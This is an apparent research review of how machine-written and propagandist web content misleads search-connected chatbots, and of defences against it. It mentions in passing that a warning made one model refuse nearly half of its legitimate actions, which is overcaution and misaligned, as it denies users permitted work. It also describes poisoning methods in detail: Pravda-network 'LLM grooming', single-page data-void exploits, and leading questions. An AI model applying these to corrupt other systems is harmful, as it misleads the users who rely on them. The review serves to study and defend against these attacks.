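If propagandists were short of text, as some evidence suggests, cheap writing should let them do much more. The Internet Research Agency had about 600 employees and an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014. Half was set aside for cash payments, which Musser thinks probably went mostly to wages. Serbian accounts appear to have posted about 17 million tweets, according to Twitter's data on government-linked campaigns. At Musser's average of $0.44 per human-written post, those tweets would have cost around $7.5 million.

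Propagandists paste the same text into many posts to save time, which helps investigators recognize a campaign. Mistakes by people writing in a foreign language also help investigators. A model can vary the wording and avoid many of the mistakes, so it may improve a campaign even if it saves little money.

But copying also let operations produce a lot of text with little writing. Many of the Egyptian and Saudi tweets in Twitter's data were automated quotations from the Quran, so a language model would have saved almost nothing on them. It is also hard to show that influence campaigns change many people's minds, so more text may not bring more influence. And propagandists don't always adopt new tools quickly. In the 2010s, some analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos), but these remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology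 existed.

The cost of writing seems to have limited the variety of false documents more than their number. An operation could post one sentence a million times, but it couldn't cheaply write a different document for each of 100,000 questions. Misleading a question-answering system on many subjects requires this variety, so cheap writing may matter more there than in the social media campaigns that Musser analyzed. This is an inference from the costs, and nobody seems to have measured it directly. Wei and colleagues consider it an open problem to test risk in a way that accounts for the attacker's budget.

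### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies part of the web. They used two detectors. Pangram's open model, trained on labeled examples of human and machine text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages containing English.

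Both detectors make many mistakes. In snapshots from before 2022, when there was very little machine text to find, Pangram's model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. It also missed more than a quarter of the English test texts that models had written in full. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}$$

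For example, if the detector flags 27% of all English pages, 4.5% of human-written pages and 72.5% of machine-generated pages, the true machine-generated share is (27 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model, with error rates that vary by language, text length and type of site. They estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without English are machine-generated. The 95% interval for the whole web is 22.9% to 24.4%.

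The uncertainty is probably larger than that interval suggests. In the non-English test, Pangram's open model caught only 36.3% of the machine-written texts. Those texts came from models of around 2023 and didn't include French, Spanish or Japanese. If the detector catches a different share of today's non-English machine text, the 17.0% could be far off. The two detectors also tend to miss the same English texts, which Visokay and colleagues say makes their estimate too low.

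The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Nearly four fifths of the growth since late 2021 came from the two least-linked tiers of sites.

These figures cover all the pages in a snapshot, including many from before language models were common, so the share among new pages is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues report that the marketing firm Graphite studied newly published English articles and found that the machine-written share rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. A level share among new articles could still raise the share among all pages as new articles replace older pages, but it wouldn't explain why growth sped up. The difference may be because Graphite counted only articles.

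The detectors respond to a page's wording, not its accuracy, so a page they label machine-written may be true. The least-linked sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a rabbit breeder in Sweden. The 24% would include an accurate price list that the dog walkers had a model tidy up, but not a false Super Bowl report that a person wrote unaided.

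## Checking the results against chatbots and search engines in use

Laboratory experiments add false documents to a fixed corpus, but ChatGPT and its competitors search the live web, where a false page competes with everything else on the subject. The companies that run these chatbots change them often and reveal little about how the chatbots choose sources. Outsiders therefore test them by asking about known falsehoods, or by publishing a page with an invented claim and waiting to see whether a chatbot repeats it.

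### Thirty questions about state propaganda

The broadest recent comparison comes from the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and sells ratings of news sources. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose sources badly, but the chatbots did fairly well in this test.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots and search engines on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard supplied the narratives and its fact-check of each. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions per narrative, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the event had happened ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web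 access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and the AI summaries that the first three display above their results.

One narrative blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. Asked why Ukraine bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI summary pointed out that the premise was wrong.

NPR checked whether each answer opened with the truth or a challenge to the premise, whether it analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a rebuttal, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled.

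On average, the chatbots rebutted the falsehoods about 75% of the time, or in roughly 135 of 180 answers. The other 25% includes muddled answers, so the chatbots repeated propaganda less often than that. The sample is also small, with only 12 answers per narrative, so a single narrative that every chatbot got wrong would lower the average by 6.7 percentage points.

The AI summaries did worse, but they still rebutted the falsehoods more than half the time. Google's succeeded most often, followed by DuckDuckGo's and then Bing's, which failed most of the time. These results cover different sets of questions because Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 and Bing for fewer than half.

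To compare these tools with ordinary search, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot or summary failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated it uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search results, and AI summaries failed more often. The standard is generous to both kinds of tool, since people may open a false search result before a true one or stop reading a chatbot's answer before the correction. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

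A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were "rare" and didn't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the 25% as an everyday error rate, but the products can still be compared on the same questions.

These chatbots resisted falsehoods much better than GPT-4 did in PoisonedRAG, but the state narratives weren't written for the test questions and competed on the web with news reports and fact-checks. Current models are also better than GPT-4.

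State media, aligned websites and social media accounts spread the 15 narratives. Some propagandists use models to write more articles, but the test didn't establish who or what wrote the pages that each chatbot found. It can't separate the effect of authorship from the effects of the subject, the sites' reputation, or the number of pages that repeated a claim.

### Errors that false documents may not explain

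Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, tested models on claims that its reporters were about to correct. From February 2026, it put a neutral question about each claim to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing the fact-check, and asked again afterward. The analysis, published in August, lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before the fact-checks were published and six after. It doesn't give the total number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare with NPR's.

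By a hand count, 27 of the 33 earlier errors involve pictures or videos. Several models treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. A model can make such a mistake by misreading an image, without retrieving any false document. In a case closer to corpus pollution, a Gemini model produced the claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Full Fact doesn't identify who or what wrote the articles.

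The second round of questions shows that an accurate page can correct models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once the fact-check was online. However, two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission after the correction appeared.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface rather than the products most people use. Google also reported that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The fact-checks were presumably online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published. Full Fact also has a stake in the results, since it is developing a benchmark for such models and its trial measures how much its articles help them.

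Another NewsGuard audit, published in Politico's magazine on September 25, 2026, examined the sources cited in 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a more direct interest in this audit's results because it sells labels meant to solve this problem.

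The audit shows that partisan sites often get through the retrieval stage, but a partisan site can still report a candidate's record correctly. A citation count also can't show whether people or models wrote the articles. The same limits apply to a test by the company Forum AI, described in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). In that test, four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. A chatbot may cite a state broadcaster to report what a government claims, or to contradict it.

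Outright disinformation sites seem to be much rarer among the sources that chat assistants cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined four assistants that cited about 28,700 sources. Around 130 citations on the war in Ukraine were to disinformation sources, and roughly three quarters of those were to Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network.

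### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to NewsGuard's findings in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models absorb them in training or find them in searches.

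In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the full breakdown: the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

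An academic team got a very different result seven weeks later. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

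The 13 questions were of three kinds:

| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three about widely covered claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching details in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

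Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, subjects on which few or no reliable pages exist. The citations appeared where there were few other sources to find. Successful grooming should have produced them for all kinds of question, including those about NATO forces, where Pravda competes with many news reports.

The data-void explanation is plausible, and a working paper by Morgan Wack, described by NPR, supports it. In that study, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce. But the five detailed questions also closely match the Pravda stories, so Pravda may have ranked highly because it had no competition, because its pages fit the questions so well, or both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask equally detailed questions about claims that reliable sites had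 also covered in detail.

The rate also varied widely between products around the 8% average. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, Grok cited it in six answers, and Copilot cited it in the remaining 28, which is 27% of Copilot's answers. The choice of search engine and the way a company filters its results may therefore matter a great deal.

#### Who wrote the articles?

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes many of the 3.6 million articles as AI-generated, while Alyukov and colleagues describe a network that translates existing material in bulk. Both could be right, because a false story written by a person and translated by a program has machine-generated English wording. Neither account gives separate counts of human-written and machine-generated articles, and the network's volume, subjects and site reputation are the same whichever account is right.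 The case therefore can't show whether human-written copies would have done better or worse.

On the web, even thousands of copies of a false claim may not be among the few pages that the retriever passes on if better-known sites already fill those places. NewsGuard links the network's 3.6 million articles to just 207 false claims. That would average about 17,000 articles per claim if every article repeated one, though many probably cover other news. Even so, none of the 96 answers about widely covered claims cited the network.

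Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a newer operation with similar aims. A website posing as an American think tank published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm had created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The cheapest current models could write that many words for about 33 cents, so the firm could have spent very little of the money on text. The pace and the lack of bylines suggest that a model wrote the reports, but they don't prove it. No one has measured how the site affected chatbots' answers.

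### Why leading questions raise the rate

NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues differ partly because the two groups questioned the chatbots differently. NewsGuard's audits use three kinds of prompt. Innocent prompts ask neutrally, leading prompts assume the falsehood is true, and malign prompts imitate someone who wants to produce propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and requested a yes or no at the start of each answer.

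A leading question can raise the rate at two stages, search and answering. The chatbot usually builds its search from the user's words, so a question that contains the false claim tends to bring up pages that make it. The answering model then has to contradict both the user and those pages. It can answer no when asked whether Ukraine bombed the monastery, but when asked *why* Ukraine bombed it, the model has to reject the premise to answer correctly, because any explanation would accept the false claim.

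The second effect can be large even when nobody has planted a false document. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots with live search on questions about same-day BBC news reports. Models that correctly answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions were right only 19% to 70% of the time when the researchers added a subtle false detail to the question. The most easily misled model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

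A high failure rate on leading questions doesn't show how much harm false pages do. A useful control would be to ask equally leading questions about falsehoods that nobody has published. If chatbots accepted 20% of the unpublished falsehoods and 30% of the published ones, only the extra 10 percentage points could be due to the false pages.

Malign prompts instead measure whether a chatbot will help write propaganda for a user who already knows what it should say. NewsGuard defends using all three kinds of prompt because real users include people with fixed opinions and people with bad intentions. That is a fair reason to test each kind, but combining the results gives a figure that describes none of these users. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that repeats falsehoods for 10% of innocent prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones would average 33%.

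The timing of a test also affects its results. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when few fact-checks exist. The academic team reused five of its questions in late April 2025, after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the claims. When a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, tried two of the same claims in November, ChatGPT and Copilot labelled both false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's figure may therefore be closer to the risk in the first days of a false story, and the academic team's figure closer to the risk after that.

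Web search has mixed effects. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits of ten chatbots, the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero because the chatbots now searched the web. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), web access made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread misinformation on others.

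### One page on an empty topic

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain filled a data void by publishing a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", a subject that almost nobody searches for. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, ChatGPT and Gemini then repeated his claim to be a talented hot-dog eater, and the trick took about 20 minutes. Futurism explains that it works on questions that a chatbot can't answer from its training and has to look up.

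Germain presents the page as his own work, so a human-written page seems to have been enough. But this was a single demonstration by a reporter looking for a weakness, and he didn't compare his page with a machine-written one.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested the idea with 56 invented topics. One false claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and another was a definition of the made-up term "algorithmic sanctuary zones". The researchers first checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on each topic, then published one page about it. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

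The page appeared in 31% of the answers, usually with a link. The table shows how much this depended on the site:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site more than six years old | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| A new site, submitted to Google by hand | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| A new site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

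None of the 135 answers about pages on the unsubmitted sites mentioned them, although these pages had almost no competition.

Guerra and colleagues report no significant difference between the three chatbots, but they compared only the chatbots' overall rates. Gemini did much worse than ChatGPT when the false page was on an old site and much better when it was on a new one, and these differences largely cancel out in the overall rates. A user's choice of chatbot may therefore matter, depending on the age of the site.

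The 31% also includes answers that only listed the page as a source and answers that warned about it. In 109 of the 504 answers (22%), the chatbot cited or used the page without a warning. Among answers that cited or used the page, 41% of those to skeptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions.

#### What affected the result, and what did not

When the researchers added two phrases from the false page to each neutral question, the page appeared in 38.7% of answers instead of 31.0%. This fits the idea that a search engine finds a false page more easily when the question uses the page's own wording.

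But questions that assumed a conspiracy, such as one about governments using 5G towers to push people into rural areas, had the lowest success rate, while false claims about a recent event had the highest. Some of the questions about recent events also assumed the falsehood, including one that asked why so many of the small aircraft were red. The chatbots may therefore have been more careful because the subject was a conspiracy, rather than because the questions were leading.

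Good prose doesn't seem to have helped pages get retrieved or cited. Before the main experiment, Guerra and colleagues looked at which relevant pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for a set of difficult search questions. Compared with other pages, those with grammatical, coherent text had 0.67 times the odds of being retrieved and 0.58 times the odds of being cited. Correct technical terms and statistics roughly doubled the odds of retrieval.

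These are only correlations, and the main experiment gives a reason to distrust them. The researchers included technical terms, statistics, citations, a summary and safety advice in 46 of their pages, and left all five out of the other ten. They detected no difference in how often the chatbots used the two groups, although with so few pages they could have missed a small effect. An experiment that changed only how fluent the prose was might also find no difference.

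ChatGPT wrote all 56 pages, and two of the researchers checked them. The researchers used a model partly to keep the style uniform, which makes the comparison of sites cleaner, but without human-written pages they couldn't compare human and machine authors. In a follow-up study, researchers could invent pairs of similar topics and randomly assign one topic in each pair to a person and the other to a model. Both pages would need the same length, the same kind of site and an equally specific false claim. The study would need many pairs because the topics differed greatly in how easily they misled the chatbots, even after the researchers accounted for the site and the type of claim.

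Whether a person or a machine wrote a false page may matter least on a topic that no other page covers. A retriever's preference for machine-written text can change the order of two competing pages, but it can't affect the order when there is only one. Authorship could still affect how much the page influences the answering model, or how convincing it is to a person who follows the link. On a well-covered topic, a false page has to outrank many true ones, so a small advantage in wording has more chances to affect its rank, but the page is also much less likely to reach the answer.

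## Choosing and judging defences

A retrieval-augmented system can filter out machine-written text, warn its answering model about false documents, limit any one document's influence on the answer, or compare documents with each other and with outside knowledge. Only the filter depends directly on whether a machine wrote a document. The other defences could work on both human and machine falsehoods, but researchers have tested most of them only on falsehoods that a model or a program produced.

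### Filtering out machine-written text

The GPT-3.5 pollution study, *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, tested such a filter by training RoBERTa, an older language model, to tell GPT-3.5's false documents from human-written text. The researchers used 12,000 retrieved passages for training and 3,000 more for testing. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written passage higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

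| False documents | AUROC after training on similar documents | AUROC after training on other GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|
| Written to a false claim | 99.7 | 64.8 |
| Revised human article | 91.4 | 50.7 |
| Ten restatements | 99.8 | 52.6 |

The detector worked well on text similar to its training data. For the last column, the researchers trained it on Wikipedia passages and GPT-3's imitations of them, chosen to match the test passages in genre, topic and length, and it did little better than guessing. A real defender usually faces the second situation, because attackers don't reveal which model and instructions they used. The revised articles were the hardest to detect in both cases, probably because people wrote most of their words.

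Even an accurate detector is a poor filter for falsehoods if machine-written pages are no more likely to be false than human ones. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, of which a model wrote 200, and one page in ten is false whoever wrote it. The filter catches 90% of the machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones:

| Pages | In the corpus | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, machine-written | 180 | 162 | 18 |
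| False, machine-written | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| True, human-written | 720 | 36 | 684 |
| False, human-written | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 780 |

The filter discards 198 true pages to remove 22 false ones, and one in ten of the remaining pages is still false. If 40% of the machine-written pages were false, the filter would lower the share of false pages from 16% to 10.8%, but it would still discard 144 true pages and keep 76 of the 80 false pages written by people.

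Such a filter makes more sense for a collection that shouldn't contain any machine-written text, such as an archive of old newspapers, because finding any there is a sign of tampering.

### Warning the answering model

A warning takes almost no effort to add. In the GPT-3.5 pollution study, the researchers told the model that a small part of the passages might be there to mislead it. They tried five wordings and averaged the results. The table gives exact match (EM), in percent, for the warning and for a voting method explained below, on the general questions with the dense retriever. Without any false documents or defence, GPT-3.5 scored 37.1%.

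| False documents added | No defence | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to a false claim | 30.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Revised human article | 27.3 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| Ten restatements | 23.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |

The warning helped a little with one kind of document, hurt with another and made no difference to the third. Its wording mattered little, since the five versions scored within two points of each other on a sample of 300 questions. Because a warning doesn't identify which passage is false, it can also make the model doubt a true one.

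In October 2026, Kanaan and colleagues reported larger effects in newer models. They added a warning to the test with 196 false notices and their legitimate counterparts, in which models rate a notice's credibility before they act on it:

| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, warning | Legitimate actions, no warning | Legitimate actions, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
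| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions by about three quarters and its legitimate actions by almost half. This is better than indiscriminate caution, which would have reduced both by the same proportion, but few people would keep an assistant that refuses almost half of its legitimate work. Gemma-2-27B had a better trade-off, with harmful actions falling by 20 percentage points and legitimate ones by 7. The warning hardly changed Qwen3-14B's behaviour.

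Longer warnings that gave examples of misleading messages and explained what was wrong with them did no better than the short one, and in some cases did worse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the misleading messages in this comparison, so the results don't show whether a warning works as well on falsehoods written by people.

Training has stronger effects. In the same study, Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse 249 machine-made false notices and to act on 249 genuine ones. They then tested the models on 204 falsehoods from outside the laboratory, consisting of fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages, many of them presumably written by people. When the models rated credibility first, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 27.3%, while its legitimate actions stayed at about 97%. Gemma-2-9B's harmful actions fell from 86.8% to 15.5%, but its legitimate actions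 also fell, from 97.5% to 83.9%.

This is encouraging evidence that a defence learned from machine falsehoods can carry over to human ones. However, training and testing used the same simulated tools, and much of the protection disappeared when the researchers didn't ask for a rating. Without the rating, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 70.9% of the harmful requests, and its results varied widely between training runs. The study also measured actions rather than answers, and a model that has learned to refuse a suspicious payment may still repeat a false date.

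### Limiting the weight of one document

Voting keeps one false document from influencing the whole answer. In the version from the GPT-3.5 pollution study, the system sorts the retrieved passages into groups by their relevance to the question, and the answering model answers once from each group. The final answer is the most common one:

$$a_{\text{vote}}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(a_i=a)$$

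Here k is the number of groups, a_i is the answer from group i, and the term in the sum is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise.

With five groups of ten passages, voting recovered between 34% and 46% of the points that GPT-3.5 had lost to each kind of false document. This comparison somewhat favors voting, because the system read fifty passages with voting and only ten without it. The researchers also tried several arrangements and reported the best. They didn't report a score for voting in a clean corpus, so it is unknown how many correct answers, if any, voting loses there. Voting also requires the model to answer every question five times.

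Suppose a system sorts fifty passages about Super Bowl 50 into five groups, with the top ten in the first group, the next ten in the second, and so on. Each group contains a true passage, but a group names the wrong stadium as soon as it contains a single false report:

| False reports naming the same stadium | Their ranks | Groups with the wrong answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 1 | True answer wins 4–1 |
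| 5 | 1st to 5th | 1 | True answer wins 4–1 |
| 3 | 5th, 15th and 25th | 3 | False answer wins 3–2 |
| 21 | Any | At least 3 | False answer wins |

When the retrieved pages are divided by rank into five groups of ten and the most common answer among the groups is chosen, three copies of a false document in three different groups do more harm than five copies that all rank near the top. An attacker may not be able to control the ranks, but 21 copies among the retrieved pages must affect at least three groups, since two groups hold only 20 pages. On a subject with few true pages, two affected groups can be enough, because the other three may each produce a different wrong answer.

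The vote counts passages regardless of who wrote them, but the author can affect how many copies there are and how much they differ. People who make independent mistakes will rarely name the same wrong stadium, so their errors split the vote. Someone who wants to deceive can paste one report onto many sites, but a system can easily delete identical copies. A model can write differently worded versions, which are much harder to recognize as copies.

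#### Why reading more did not help

A simpler defence is to give the answering model more passages so that true ones dilute the false ones, but in the GPT-3.5 pollution study this barely reduced the share of correct answers lost, and sometimes increased it. The researchers measured the loss for each number of passages against the score for the same number from a clean corpus. They suggest that answering models rely on a few highly relevant passages, however many they receive. A false document written for the question is likely to be one of those few.

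Retrieving extra passages weakened the attack in PoisonedRAG, where false texts had filled almost all the places among the retrieved passages. Retrieving more may therefore help when false documents have crowded out the true ones, but not when the model already has true passages and follows the false one anyway.

### Comparing claims and sources

Some newer defences try to work out which documents are right when they disagree. MADAM-RAG, which Wang and colleagues published together with RAMDocs, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary. The first copies then read the summary and can defend or change their answers. This continues for up to three rounds and stops early if no answer changes.

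The method did well on FaithEval, a set of questions with one right answer and contradictory documents. With Llama 3.3 70B, it answered 43.1% correctly, compared with 27.3% when the model read all the documents together. On RAMDocs, where a question can have several right answers and some documents are irrelevant, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%. Accuracy still fell as the number of false documents increased from one to three, although it stayed above that of the other methods tested.

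RAMDocs averages 5.5 documents per question, so three rounds take about twenty model calls instead of one. A single round would take a third as many. On FaithEval, one round reached 37.8% and produced about two thirds of the total gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from reading documents separately and comparing the answers, and less from the debate.

The false documents in RAMDocs are ordinary web texts in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one. They test a defence against a single changed name or date, but not against a whole article that a person or model wrote to persuade.

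#### MIRAGE

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, presented a defence in July that compares individual sentences. It splits 20 retrieved passages into sentences and pairs up similar ones from different passages. A small language model then judges whether the sentences in each pair support or contradict each other. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against the leading claims. Each claim gets a score:

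$$s=\ln(1+n)+0.5\,t+0.3\,r$$

n is the number of claims that support it, t is a preset trust value for the website, and r is the retriever's score, scaled so that the highest is 1. MIRAGE drops claims that score badly or conflict with others. If those left come from at least two websites and don't contradict each other too much, the answering model writes its answer from them. Otherwise it ignores the retrieved passages and answers from memory.

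Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that call for long answers. They scored each answer by checking its claims against a separate web search. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 75.9 without any documents:

| Retrieved passages | No defence | MADAM-RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unaltered | 85.3 | – | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 61.9 | 83.4 |
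| All altered | 39.9 | 39.7 | 78.0 |

These gains are large and require little computation. MIRAGE needs only one answer from the main model, plus at most about 424 comparisons by the small model on a local computer. But when all the passages were altered, MIRAGE rejected them every time, so the score of 78.0 measures how well GPT-4o-mini answers from memory when told to be careful. None of the ten other defences in the test did as well with altered passages as GPT-4o-mini did without documents. The questions therefore favour a defence that can ignore retrieved passages when they are unreliable. Ignoring them would be much less useful for questions about last week's news or a company's private files, which were not in the model's training data.

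MIRAGE also rejected the retrieved passages for 12.8% of questions when nobody had altered them. The average score on these four sets still rose slightly, but on a subject the model doesn't know, each such rejection could prevent a correct answer.

MIRAGE may also have detected the altered passages by their missing web addresses and not by their false claims. When Eletter and colleagues removed the two-website rule, the score with all passages altered fell from 78.0 to 57.3, whereas removing the limit on contradictions lowered it only to 74.2. The rule's large effect is odd, because the original passages came from many websites. However, the instructions for altering passages forbade web addresses, and MIRAGE assigns every passage without an address to a single "unknown" site. If the altered passages lost their addresses this way, the rule would have treated them as coming from one site.

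GPT-4o-mini made all the alterations by lightly editing real passages, one at a time. The resulting falsehoods tend to disagree with each other, which makes them easier to reject than a coordinated campaign. Suppose two forum pages name the same wrong stadium and one Wikipedia page names the right one, all with the same retriever score. MIRAGE gives forums a trust value of 0.20 and Wikipedia 0.90. Excluding the retriever score, each false claim scores ln 2 + 0.10, or 0.79, and the true one scores 0.45. As with voting, copies that agree can outscore the truth, whether people or machines wrote them. The search for counter-evidence might still correct the result, but Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated falsehoods may look trustworthy.

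#### Scoring credibility

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) instead has a model judge credibility. It breaks documents into short statements, such as "Levi's Stadium – located in – Santa Clara", and the model scores each one from 0 to 10. It then ranks the statements by relevance (40%) and credibility (60%), and links the best ones into a chain that leads to the answer. It is meant for questions that combine several facts.

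The researchers added one false document per question to three sets of such questions. The table gives EM, in percent, for Llama 3 8B:

| Documents and defence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false document, no defence | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| One false document, no defence | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Excluding documents with low model-assigned scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
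| ReliableRAG with model-assigned scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG told which document is false | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

The last row is an upper limit, because a real system doesn't know which document is false. When a model assigned the scores, results were 10 to 16 points lower. With these scores, simply excluding low-scoring documents came within 1.7 points of ReliableRAG on HotpotQA but did clearly worse on the other two datasets. Some of ReliableRAG's advantage there may come from its chains of statements, which help with multi-step questions whether or not any document is false.

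Jiang and colleagues had the model GLM-4-Flash write all the false documents and took the true ones from Wikipedia. A scorer could therefore do well by recognizing machine-written text, without judging whether it is true. Like the filter in the earlier example, such a scorer would miss false documents written by people and reject true ones written by a model. The test would have to include both kinds of document to rule this out.

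ReliableRAG also has to extract and score every statement before anyone asks a question. A company could do this for its own files, but doing it for a large part of the web would take a lot of computation. Answering then takes less computation, because the chains contain about a quarter as much text as the full documents.

Reconstruct to Discriminate, the defence that Peng and colleagues propose with MisBench, checks a text against an outside source. The model uses the source to reconstruct what a text on the same subject should contain, then compares this reconstruction with the text being checked. This should work whether a person or a machine wrote the text, as long as the source covers the disputed fact. However, the model has to run an extra search and generate more text, and the method offers little protection if the source is wrong or out of date. MisBench has no human-written falsehoods,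 so it can't be used to test whether the method works equally well on them.

### Correcting the retriever's preference for machine text

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of reducing source bias. In one, they took the wrong answers for training only from passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions. This made the bias much weaker, but the retrievers also ranked relevant passages less well, probably because they had less practice with passages that look relevant but aren't.

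The other correction works on a finished retriever. Huang and colleagues subtracted the vector of each human-written passage from the vector of its machine-written version, and found that these differences point in similar directions across subjects. They averaged the differences for 1,100 pairs of passages and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction n. They then removed that direction from the vector v of every passage:

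$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

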